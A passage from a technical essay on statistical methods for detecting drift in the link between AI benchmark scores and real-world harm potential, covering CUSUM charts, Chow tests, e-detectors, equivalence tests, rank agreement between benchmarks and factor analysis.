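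### Pooling several residuals

Several small residuals in the same direction can be more informative together than any one of them alone. Suppose four new anchors give standardized residuals (each residual divided by its prediction standard error) of 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. None is close to 1.96, but all four are positive.

If the baseline still holds, each residual has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the residuals are also independent, the sum of four has a standard deviation of √4, or 2. Here the sum is 3.7, so the pooled z is 3.7/2, or 1.85. The one-sided P value is 0.03, which is suggestive evidence that uplift has risen above the baseline.

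That P value is too small because the four residuals are not independent. The analyst measured them all from the same fitted line. If the line is 2 points too low at a score of 80, every model with that score gets a residual 2 points too high, and the pooled test counts this one error as four separate pieces of evidence.

The size of this problem depends on how much of the error the models share. Suppose all four models score 80 and the baseline comes from the original five. The variance of each prediction error is then proportional to 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. The 1 is the scatter of the new result, and the other 1.1 is error in the fitted line, which all four models share. Any two residuals then have a correlation of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. This raises the standard deviation of the sum from 2 to 3.2 and lowers z from 1.85 to 1.15. The P value rises to 0.12, which is weak evidence for drift.

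*Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample* (McCracken, 2012) gives a simpler correction. If an analyst fits a baseline once to R observations and uses it to predict P new ones, the variance of the average error is 1 + P/R times what it would be if the errors were independent. With five old anchors and four new ones, the variance is 1.8 times as large. But the formula assumes that the new models score similarly to the old ones. Frontier models usually score higher, so their shared error is larger.

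The residuals are less correlated when the new trials are noisier. If each trial has its own sampling error of 4 points, as in the earlier example, the correlation falls to 0.07 and the corrected z is about 1.7. The correction therefore matters most when the new trials are precise and the baseline is imprecise.

Another option is to refit the baseline after every anchor and use each updated line only to predict the next result. Nielsen and Whitby (2012), in *A Joint Chow Test for Structural Instability*, note that the resulting "recursive residuals" are independent if the errors are normal and the predictors are fixed. The disadvantage for safety monitoring is that refitting shifts the baseline toward the drifted results. In the example, adding the result of 31 points raises the prediction for a model that scores 90 from 27.2 to 32.3. If that model's uplift is 35, it is only 2.7 points above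 the new line, compared with 7.8 above the original. It is safer to keep the original line and correct for its shared error, using the recursive residuals as a supplementary check.

### Cumulative sum charts

A pooled test needs a starting point, but analysts rarely know when drift began. If the relationship held for six anchors and changed at the seventh, the six ordinary residuals would dilute the later ones. Factory engineers have the same problem when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment, and they often use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives its formula for detecting an upward shift:

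new total = max(0, old total + standardized residual − k).

The allowance k is subtracted each time so that ordinary noise does not build up. The best choice is half the shift the analyst wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. The total returns to zero whenever it would become negative, which discards old evidence of stability. For the four residuals above, the calculation is:

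| Anchor | Standardized residual | After subtracting 0.5 | Chart total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The software company SigmaXL gives 4 or 5 as the typical alarm level, so a total of 1.8 would not raise an alarm. If the total later raised an alarm without first returning to zero, the analyst would estimate that drift began at the second anchor, the first one after the total was last at zero.

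The usual alarm level suits a factory that takes many measurements a day. According to Bourazas, a level of 4.1 gives one false alarm per 370 observations on average. A developer that runs one trial a year would wait centuries for a false alarm, but would also detect real drift very slowly. The next table shows this trade-off, using an approximation from Bourazas.

| Alarm level | Average number of anchors before a false alarm | Average number of anchors to detect a shift of one standard error |
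|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 370 | 8.5 |
| 2.2 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 1.4 | 19 | 3.3 |

With an alarm level of 1.4, the fourth residual in the example would raise an alarm. That level seems more sensible for annual trials, since one unnecessary investigation every 19 anchors is a small burden. Even then, detecting drift takes more than three anchors on average, and several generations of models could come out in that time.

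Developers can detect a shift sooner after an event that might have changed the relationship, such as a new training method. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes starting the chart at half the alarm level instead of at zero. For a chart with an alarm level of 5, this reduces the average time to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 observations to about 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 observations to 430. In the example, a chart with an alarm level of 4 would start at 2 and reach 3.7 by the fourth anchor, still slightly below the alarm level.

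The CUSUM chart is worse than a simple limit on individual residuals at catching sudden, large changes, so it is worth running both. According to the same chapter, a CUSUM takes an average of 2.6 observations to detect a shift of three standard errors, compared with 2.0 for a chart that checks each observation separately.

Shared baseline errors also affect the chart. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between successive observations reduces the average time to a false alarm from 200 observations to 38. The five-model baseline produces a similar correlation between residuals at a score of 80. The effect here may be worse, because the correlation in Bourazas's example fades with time, whereas an error in a frozen baseline affects every later residual.

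An alarm also does not show which kind of breakdown has occurred. In another of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation without changing the average shortens the time to an alarm from 200 observations to about 15. Because growing scatter can look like an upward shift, the analyst should plot the individual residuals before deciding that uplift has risen.

### The Chow test

The pooled test and the chart detect residuals in one direction. Chow's *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960) presented a more general test of whether new observations belong to the same regression as old ones. The analyst fits a line to the old anchors and sums the squared residuals, then repeats this with the old and new anchors together. If the relationship has not changed, adding the new anchors should increase the sum only moderately.

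In the five-model example, the squared residuals sum to 3.6. Adding the new result of 31 points raises the sum to 31.1. The test statistic is the increase per new anchor divided by the original sum per degree of freedom, or 27.5/(3.6/3) = 22.9. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 10.1, so the test detects a change. With one new anchor, the Chow test is equivalent to the prediction interval test, and its statistic is the square of 4.8, the ratio found earlier.

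With several new anchors, this predictive form of the test checks whether at least one of them is inconsistent with the old relationship (Dufour, 1980). Because it squares the residuals, it can detect growing scatter or a change in rank order, where positive and negative residuals would cancel out in a pooled test. But squaring also removes the signs, so the test doesn't count several residuals in the same direction as extra evidence of drift. For example, residuals of 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 are all positive, but their squares average 0.97, almost exactly what chance would produce. With only five old anchors, that average would have to be about 9 to raise an alarm.

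Another form of the test fits a separate line to the new anchors and compares it with the old one. This can show whether the level or the slope has changed, but it requires at least three new anchors, since a straight line fits any two points perfectly. In a simulation from MathWorks' *Power of the Chow Test*, this form detected a small change 72% of the time, compared with 65% for the predictive form.

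Both forms need a date that separates old anchors from new ones. McCracken found that the tests lose power as that date gets further from the real change, and as the real change gets closer to the end of the data. Recent drift, which matters most for the next release, is therefore the hardest to detect. An analyst should set the date from a known event, such as the first model trained with a new method. Trying every date and keeping the most striking result would greatly increase the false alarm rate.

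Chow's test also assumes independent, normally distributed errors. Nielsen and Whitby simulated a related test on 50 observations, with extreme errors occurring more often than a normal distribution would produce. The test raised false alarms about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Screening the data for normality first reduced this to about 6%, but with only five anchor results, such a screen would almost never detect non-normal errors.

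In *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, Andrews generalizes the test to other kinds of errors, even with a single new observation. Such methods estimate the usual distribution of errors from the old data. With five old anchors and one new one, the new residual has a one-in-six chance of being the largest even if nothing has changed, so an analyst who assumes nothing about the shape of the errors cannot reach the 5% level.

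### Looking at the data more than once

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test, run once. If an analyst tests each of ten new anchors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Nielsen and Whitby correct for this by comparing the largest of the ten test statistics with the values that the largest of ten would take by chance. To keep the overall rate at 5% with ten anchors, each test needs a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

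Repeatedly testing the accumulated data has a similar effect, though a weaker one because successive tests use many of the same results. A two-sided test at the 5% level after each of five equally informative anchors gives a 14% chance of a false alarm, and testing after each of ten gives 19%. A developer could avoid the problem by analyzing the data only once, on a preset date, but that would mean ignoring alarming results until then.

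Sequential tests let analysts check for drift after each result. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, for example that there is no drift and that uplift has risen by one standard error. After each standardized residual z, the analyst multiplies a running ratio by e^(z − 0.5), which is how much more likely that residual is under drift than under no drift. For the four residuals, the multipliers are 0.90, 1.49, 1.82 and 2.23, and their product is 5.5. If the analyst accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing drift, the test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 16 and accepts "no drift" when it falls to 0.21. Since 5.5 is between these thresholds, the analyst should collect another anchor.

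That ratio is also an e-value, a measure of evidence that works like the winnings from a fair bet. The analyst bets $1 against the claim that there is no drift. If there is no drift, the bet cannot make money on average, and the chance that the $1 ever becomes $20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks. In the example, the $1 has become $5.50, and three more residuals of 1.1 would take it past $20.

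*E-detectors* (2022) extends this idea to drift that begins at an unknown time. The analyst starts a new $1 bet before each anchor and adds up the winnings from every bet. In the example, the total after each anchor is 0.9, 2.8, 7.0 and 17.8. An alarm level of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 anchors before a false alarm. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows how to combine detectors designed for different sizes of change, which helps because nobody knows how large the drift will be.

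E-detectors have guarantees that hold in small samples and do not require normal errors. They can use outcomes such as success and failure directly, which suits novice trials. They detect drift more slowly than methods with simpler assumptions when those assumptions are correct. Their guarantees fail if all the residuals share an error from a frozen baseline, so an analyst should use recursive residuals in that case or include the baseline's uncertainty in the calculation.

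### A baseline that can wander

The tests so far ask whether the relationship has changed at all. A Bayesian drift model starts from the assumption that it probably changes a little all the time and estimates how far it has moved. In a simple version,

uplift = level + 0.38 × score + error,

where the level takes a random step between trials. The analyst chooses a typical size for these steps before seeing the new result. If the steps are tiny, the model treats most of a surprising residual as noise, and if they are large, it treats most of the residual as drift.

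Suppose again that the trial finds 31 points and the combined standard error is 4.3. The model's estimate of the drift is the residual of 7.6 multiplied by d²/(d² + 4.3²), where d is the typical step.

| Typical step (points) | Estimated drift | Standard deviation of the estimate | Probability that drift exceeds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 42% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 64% |

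The same trial gives a probability anywhere from 2% to 64%, depending on the assumed step size, which the data can barely test. Critics of Bayesian methods could fairly say that the result just reflects the author's assumptions. The other methods also depend on choices, such as the alarm level and the size of the shift to look for, and the effect of those choices is easier to overlook. The best safeguard is to register the step size in advance and report results for several alternatives alongside it.

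The probabilities are also more useful for decisions than a result of "significant" or "not significant". Suppose a 5-point change is dangerous and false reassurance is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. Precautions are then justified when the probability of such a change exceeds 1%, and the probability is above that even in the most optimistic row of the table.

A drift model's estimate becomes less certain when nobody runs a trial. With a typical step of 5 points, the standard deviation of the estimated drift is 3.3 points just after a trial and rises to 9.3 after three more steps without another one. A Chow test or a CUSUM chart would stay at its last value, which a reader could mistake for evidence that no drift had occurred.

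An analyst could let the slope drift as well as the level, but a handful of anchor results cannot show which of the two has changed. A higher line and a steeper line would fit a few models with similar scores and high uplift equally well. The prediction for the next, stronger system would then depend on which of the two the analyst had assumed was more likely to change.

### When "no drift detected" is evidence of stability

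Failing to detect drift does not show that the relationship is stable. PanelBox's *Chow Test*, a page in a statistical software manual, warns that the test may have low power when samples are small or change is gradual. In the example with a combined standard error of 4.3 points, the conventional two-sided test would miss a true drift of 8 points more than half the time. A developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant drift" after a trial that had little chance of finding any, and a smaller, cheaper trial would make that result even more likely.

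The right way to support a claim of stability is an equivalence test. The analyst first sets a margin, the largest drift that would not change the release decision. A standard test assumes there is no drift, but an equivalence test assumes the true drift is at least as large as the margin unless the data rule that out. The analyst calculates a 90% interval for the drift and claims stability only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This keeps the chance of wrongly claiming stability to 5%, because only one end of the interval can be wrong at a time.

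Suppose the margin is 5 points and a trial gives a residual of 0.5. With a standard error of 4.3, the 90% interval runs from −6.6 to 7.6. The result is inconclusive because it shows neither drift nor stability. With a standard error of 2, the interval would be −2.8 to 3.8, and the analyst could say that any drift is probably smaller than 5 points.

A developer worried only about false reassurance can test just the upper end of the interval. This test is easier to pass but still demanding. If there is no drift, an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin requires a combined standard error of about 2. The baseline prediction already has a standard error of 1.6, so the new trial's standard error can be at most about 1.2, which would take about 2,200 people per group. That number assumes an unrealistically precise baseline.

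The existing biology trials could establish little about drift. If a repeat of the Active Site trial had the same precision and found the same ratio of 1.42, the 90% interval for the change would still run from a fall of about half to a 2.1-fold rise. At best, the two trials could rule out that the effect of models on novices had much more than doubled.

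## Checking whether benchmarks still rank models alike

Between anchor trials, analysts can check whether two benchmarks that once ranked models in the same order still do. If a virology exam and a laboratory troubleshooting test used to agree and now disagree, at least one has probably begun to measure something else. The check cannot show which of them still tracks harm potential. It is also easy to misread, because agreement also falls when the models are closer together in ability.

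### Measuring agreement

Before looking at new results, the analyst should name a pair of benchmarks that ranked models alike in the past. Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms if nothing had changed. The analyst then keeps only the models with scores on both benchmarks, ideally run with the same version, tools and computing budget, and divides them into windows by release date. The windows should not overlap, because a model that appears in two windows makes their results more alike.

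Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties,

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models. It is the share of pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Both statistics run from −1 to +1.

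If two tests rank six models identically, except that the top two models swap places, as do the middle two and the bottom two, the tests order 3 of the 15 pairs differently. Tau is then (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60, and rho is 0.83. If instead the best model on one test comes fourth on the other and the rest keep their order, three pairs are still reversed and tau is still 0.60, but rho drops to 0.66 because it squares the differences in rank. Rho is therefore better at detecting a single model that is badly out of place, such as one trained on the exam questions.

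Rho is usually larger than tau. For normally distributed scores, a rho of 0.79 corresponds to a tau of about 0.6, so a threshold chosen for one does not suit the other. If a test is so coarse that many models tie, analysts should use tau-b, a version of tau that corrects for ties.

### Testing whether agreement has fallen

Suppose rho was 0.79 among 20 older models and is 0.50 among 10 newer ones. The usual test first applies Fisher's transformation, atanh, which stretches the scale near 1 so that the errors are roughly normal:

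z = (atanh(0.79) − atanh(0.50)) / √(1/(20 − 3) + 1/(10 − 3)).

The numerator is 1.07 − 0.55 = 0.52 and the standard error is 0.45, so z is about 1.2 and the two-sided P value is about 0.24. Fisher's formula is for ordinary correlations, and rho has a slightly larger standard error, which would lower z slightly. The result is inconclusive. The 95% interval is 0.53 to 0.91 for the older models and −0.19 to 0.86 for the newer ones, so the true agreement could have fallen sharply or even improved.

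An analyst would need about 60 models in each window to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.79 to 0.50. With 20 models in one window and 10 in the other, the true correlation would have to fall to about −0.2 to give the same chance. Rank agreement has many more data points than the anchor comparison, but it is still a weak test for a single pair of benchmarks.

A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a particular distribution. The analyst draws 20 models at random from the older window and 10 from the newer one, allowing repeats in both, then calculates the change in rho. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the changes form the interval. Developers often release several versions of one model, which tend to resemble each other, so it is better to draw whole model families than individual models. Ten models from three families contain less information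 than ten unrelated models, and Fisher's formula does not adjust for this. A bootstrap over only three families would also be unreliable, so the analyst should report the number of families.

Resampling the models shows how much the result depends on which models were available. Analysts can also resample the questions to see how much it depends on which ones the test happened to include.

### Why agreement falls when models are closer together

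Range restriction is a fall in correlation that occurs only because the models are closer together in ability. Suppose one benchmark measures ability, and scores on a second equal those on the first plus a random scatter of 9.7 points. The correlation between them then depends on the size of the scatter relative to the spread of ability among the models.

| Spread of ability (standard deviation, points) | Scatter between the benchmarks (points) | Correlation |
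|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 19.4 | 0.72 |

When the spread halves, the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.72, and when the spread quarters, it falls to 0.46, although the relationship between the benchmarks has not changed. In the last row, the relationship has deteriorated because the scatter has doubled, but the correlation is also 0.72. An analyst who sees only the correlation cannot tell whether the spread has narrowed or the relationship has weakened. Rank correlations behave in almost the same way.

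In general, if the spread of ability becomes u times what it was, a correlation of r becomes

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

By this formula, the fall from 0.79 to 0.50 in the earlier example could occur without drift if the newer models' spread were about 45% of the older models'. This is quite plausible because an older window may include everything from small chat models to the best reasoning models of its day, while a recent window of frontier models contains close competitors.

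The formula also works in reverse. If the newer models have half the spread, their correlation of 0.50 corresponds to 0.76 over the old spread, close to the original 0.79. The correction doesn't add any information, so the interval stays wide, going from −0.19 to 0.86 before the correction to −0.36 to 0.96 after it. The correction also assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere, so it fails if one benchmark is near saturation.

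Matching the windows avoids some of these assumptions. The analyst picks older models whose spread in ability is about the same as that of the newer ones, then recalculates rho. If rho is 0.55 among the matched older models, a value of 0.50 among the newer ones is unremarkable. Matching works best on a third measure of ability, because choosing models by their score on one of the two benchmarks partly selects for luck. Matching also shrinks the sample, since the older window may contain only eight or nine models that are close enough together.

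Another option is to track the scatter. In the table, it stays at 9.7 points while the correlation falls by half, and it increases only when the relationship between the benchmarks gets worse. When that relationship is roughly linear, I expect the scatter to be a more useful warning sign than rho or tau.

### Allowing for noisy scores

Measurement error also lowers agreement, especially when models have similar scores. On a 200-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the test's reliability, which is the share of variance in observed scores that reflects real differences, is about 89%. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, reliability falls to 42%.

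Two such tests would have an observed correlation of about 0.42 even if they measured exactly the same ability. The standard correction for this divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.50 between tests with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 becomes 0.67. Schultzberg subtracted the sampling variances for the same purpose in product tests.

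Analysts should correct the correlation for unreliability separately in each window, since reliability falls as models bunch together. Applying the range restriction formula to the corrected value also requires care, because the formula needs the spread of true ability, and noise makes the observed spread too wide. When reliability is very low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, a sign that the scores contain too little information for the comparison.

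### How well benchmarks usually agree

The research organization Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database, with a median of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's page gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and in one passage it swaps the figures for same and different categories.

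Benchmarks on different subjects agree almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks on the same subject (0.79), so high agreement between two virology tests is little evidence that either measures anything specific to virology. Both may mostly reflect general ability. They could also lose their link to harm potential together, for example if new training methods made models better at written exams but not at guiding laboratory work. A fall in agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but stable agreement is only weak evidence that the benchmarks still track harm potential.

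Some of Epoch's pairs have as few as five models in common. With five models, a rho of 0.73 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.0, so the median over many pairs is far more informative than any single correlation. Epoch also warns that release dates affect the results. METR's time horizon measurements cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would put models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so it is more likely to disagree with other tests. An analyst who compared the two correlations without allowing for this range restriction could easily mistake it for drift.

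Concern that rankings depend on the choice of benchmark predates the current models. Patel and colleagues cite Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, who argued in 2020 that leaderboard ranks match what users want only by accident, and Dehghani and colleagues, who in 2021 described a "benchmark lottery" in which the choice of tasks can reorder the systems. Researchers have since developed a formal method for comparing benchmarks, benchmark agreement testing, which evaluates a benchmark partly by whether it ranks models the same way as comparable benchmarks.

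In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated each benchmark's average tau with others in the same field, using 15 benchmarks and 11 models, and found values from 0.52 to 0.79. They call values above 0.7 high and values below 0.4 low. These cut-offs are hard to apply elsewhere, because the models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and benchmarks would probably agree less when ranking similar frontier models. A benchmark's past agreement with the others, measured over a similar spread of models, is a better standard.

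A benchmark with low agreement may still be a good one. The mathematics competition AIME 2024 had the lowest tau but received the highest overall quality score from Qian and colleagues, mainly because it separated strong models from weak ones well. A new test of practical laboratory help might disagree with established exams because it measures something they miss. Analysts who dropped it for disagreeing could lose their best warning that the established exams are falsely reassuring.

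### Public and hidden scores in one competition

A competition for AI agents tests more directly whether a public ranking carries over to new tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to build agents for industrial maintenance. All teams used the same language model. In one track they improved how the agents planned a task, and in the other how the agents carried it out. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organizers then ran each team's best public submission on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar types of equipment.

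| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Rho between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Change in average score, public to hidden (points) | −11.3 | −1.4 |

Average scores on the planning track fell considerably, but the models kept some of their original order. On the execution track, the average barely changed even though the original ranking no longer held. Checking only the averages would have made execution look like the more trustworthy track.

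Thirteen teams are too few to support the competition report's conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues give a 95% bootstrap interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the same result and call it "suggestive only". The evidence that the two tracks differ is somewhat better. Fisher's test gives a z of about 2.5 for the difference between their correlations, 0.69 and −0.13, although it ignores the many ties and the fact that some teams entered both tracks.

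Noise could account for much of the low correlation. With 11 scenarios, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 15 points. The leader on the public execution scenarios went from 8 successes out of 11 to 5, while two teams further down went from 5 to 7. Because the organizers picked each team's best public score, some of the leaders were probably lucky. The teams also all used the same language model, which kept their scores closer together than those of competing models would be.

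Rankings can also change depending on how organizers combine scores. One component was supposed to count for 10% of each track's score, but it added almost nothing because the organizers left it on a scale of 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner stayed first in only 44% of them. An analyst comparing two windows should therefore check that the benchmark's developers did not change the weights between them.

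### Cybersecurity tasks that share a name

Benchmarks can agree closely by one measure and poorly by another. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for 10 models on 23 tasks from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. A single principal component accounted for 95% of the variance in scores, which suggests that nearly all the tasks measure the same thing. Yet two benchmarks ranked the models quite differently on two skills they both test, with a tau-b of 0.29 for vulnerability scoring and 0.24 for identifying who carried out an attack.

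In an invented example, six models score 10, 12, 14, 80, 82 and 84 on one test, and 14, 12, 10, 84, 82 and 80 on another. The correlation between the scores is above 0.99 because both tests separate three weak models from three strong ones. But the second test reverses the order within each group, so Kendall's tau is only 0.20. Release decisions usually depend on the order within the strong group. According to Berriche and colleagues, Perlitz and colleagues showed in 2024 that high correlations between overall scores can hide disagreement about rankings.

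The two low values are imprecise. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a tau-b of 0.24 means the two tests rank about 17 of those pairs in opposite order. If the tests' rankings were unrelated, tau would have a standard error of about 0.25 with ten models, so neither value is clearly different from zero.

Berriche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to scoring rules. In vulnerability scoring, one benchmark reports the average error, where lower is better, and the other converts the error to a percentage, where higher is better. The two benchmarks also use different rules to extract an answer from a model's response. For identifying attackers, one benchmark can give credit for a related group or an alternative name, while the other marks answers only as right or wrong.

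Details such as output limits and the treatment of unreadable answers can affect scores far more than differences between models do. On one benchmark, a limit of five output tokens caused every request to GPT-5.4 to fail, and the model scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. On another benchmark, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the model scored 100% because the benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total.

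The team then reran all eight benchmarks with prompts, answer extraction and other settings made as uniform as possible. If settings made no difference to the ranking, the rho between the old and new rankings would be 1. It was 0.42 to 0.73 for six benchmarks, 0.03 for a seventh and −0.47 for the last. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Across 5,000 bootstrap samples of the questions, every such move kept its direction in at least 97.7% of samples. The moves are therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions, though the samples do not show what would happen with different models.

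If a developer updates its testing software between two windows, agreement could fall by this much even if the benchmarks still measure the same things. Analysts should run both windows with the same code, or at least rerun some older models with the new code. If they have stored the models' full answers, they can apply a new grading rule to both old and new results. Changes to prompts or token limits require new runs because they affect the answers themselves.

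### Predicting one benchmark from another

Rank agreement describes a group of models, but a residual can show which model is out of line. The method is the same as for an anchor, except that a second benchmark takes the anchor's place. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, applied it to 34 models from 10 developers, using SWE-bench Verified for programming and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The correlation is 0.72, and the fitted line is

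GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench, so the line predicts a GPQA score of 87.9. Its actual GPQA score was 91.3, a residual of about +3.5. A positive residual means a model is better at science questions than its programming score would suggest, and a negative one means it is worse.

The 95% prediction interval is about 16 points either way, or about 18 for a frontier model after allowing for uncertainty in the line. Five models released after Amin fixed the data all fell inside the interval, but this was an easy test to pass because, at the top of the SWE-bench range, the interval covers nearly every GPQA score from about 70 to 100.

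Amin focuses mainly on changes between models from the same developer. DeepSeek's residual falls from +11.2 for V2.5 to −4.7 for V3.2, which Amin interprets as a lasting shift from reasoning to programming that began in pretraining. Even if the scores are right, this 15.9-point drop is weak evidence of such a shift. Residuals are typically 8.2 points in size, so two of them typically differ by 11.6 points, which makes the drop only 1.4 standard errors.

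Some of the scores also appear to be wrong. For two DeepSeek models, the GPQA scores in Amin's table match the scores on a different test, MMLU-Pro, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The table's score for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the most negative residual of any recent model, does not match the score in Anthropic's system card. The last column below uses the developers' scores and Amin's original line.

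| Model | GPQA in Amin's table | GPQA reported by the developer | Residual in Amin's table | Residual with the developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 66.2 | 41.3 | +11.2 | −13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.9 | 59.1 | +8.0 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1 | 89.9 | −13.1 | +2.7 |

DeepSeek's residual now starts negative, so its supposed change from positive to negative disappears. The largest of the programming-heavy excursions that Amin reports for Anthropic also disappears. Some entries are wrong, but the scores for the later DeepSeek V4 Pro match those in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

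Refitting the line with these three of the 34 entries corrected raises the correlation from 0.72 to about 0.85 and the slope from 0.51 to about 0.70. The errors had made the two benchmarks look much less closely related than they are. If the errors had been only in the newer of two windows, they would have looked like drift. An analyst should check the most extreme residuals against the developers' own reports before looking for any other explanation, since this takes only a few minutes.

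The corrected data also show range restriction. Among the 19 models that score above 70 on SWE-bench, the correlation is about 0.57, compared with 0.85 for all 34.

A real change of sign would show that a developer's newer models are relatively better at one of the two tests than its older ones were, but it would not show why. Amin reports that GPT-5.4's residual goes from −1.8 to +6.0 when the model uses more computing power to answer, so the sign can change without new training. A model can also improve on both tests and still cross to the other side of the line, so a change of sign doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at anything.

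Neither of these benchmarks measures harm potential, but analysts could apply the method to a pair that comes closer, such as a biology knowledge exam and a test of troubleshooting failed experiments. A model that did much better at troubleshooting than its exam score predicted would be a good candidate for the next anchor study, because the exam score alone might make it look safer than it is. But with an interval as wide as Amin's, analysts could detect only a very large departure from the prediction.

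## Estimating the few dimensions behind many benchmark scores

Comparing benchmarks in pairs quickly becomes unwieldy. The 39 benchmarks in Epoch AI's capabilities index make 741 pairs. Because most benchmarks rank models similarly, analysts can instead summarize all the scores with a few underlying dimensions and check how a dangerous-capability test relates to them. How many dimensions they find, and how large the first one is, depends heavily on choices they make before the calculation.

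### From a table of scores to a few dimensions

The analyst first subtracts each benchmark's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. Without this step, a benchmark with scores from 5 to 95 would influence the results far more than one with scores from 60 to 75. Before standardizing, some analysts apply the logit transformation, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% then becomes an increase of 0.75, compared with 0.41 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

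Few models have a score on every benchmark. The analyst can drop models with missing scores, or fill each gap with the average score of the most similar models. The analyst can also fill the gaps with rough guesses, compute the components, replace the guesses with the values the components predict, and repeat until the values settle. Filled-in scores tend to follow the general pattern, so they can make the table look simpler than it is. They may also be too high, because developers have a reason not to publish poor results.

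Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores, called components, that capture the most variance. Each standardized benchmark has a variance of 1, so ten benchmarks have a total of 10. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of that total it accounts for. If every pair of the ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, or 73% of the variance.

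Random numbers also produce components, so the analyst needs a rule for which ones to keep. In Horn's parallel analysis, published in 1965, the analyst generates many random tables of the same shape and keeps only components whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables. In random tables of 30 models and 10 benchmarks, the two largest eigenvalues average about 2 and 1.6. If the real table gives 6.8 and 1.3, the analyst keeps the first component and drops the second. When the real table has gaps, the random tables should have the same gaps, filled in the same way.

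Parallel analysis can miss small dimensions when the first one is very large. In the example, the first component leaves only 3.2 units of variance for the other nine, whereas the first component of a random table leaves about 8. The second component accounts for 40% of the remaining variance and still fails the test. Parallel analysis could easily miss a skill that matters for an attack but appears in only two or three of the benchmarks.

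### Ability and measurement error

PCA tries to account for every difference between models, including mistakes. When an output limit cut GPT-5.4's score on one cybersecurity benchmark to 0.3%, a PCA would have treated the result as a real difference in ability. Factor analysis instead gives each benchmark a part of its own:

score = loadings × shared factors + benchmark-specific part.

In his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns points out that PCA in effect sets the last term to zero. Factor analysis estimates that term, so an odd prompt or marking rule on one benchmark distorts the shared factors less.

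*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and parallel analysis kept one factor. With a single factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. GPQA Diamond has a loading of 0.943, so the factor accounts for 89% of its variance. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, has a loading of 0.768, which gives a share of 59%. The average share across the ten benchmarks is 75%.

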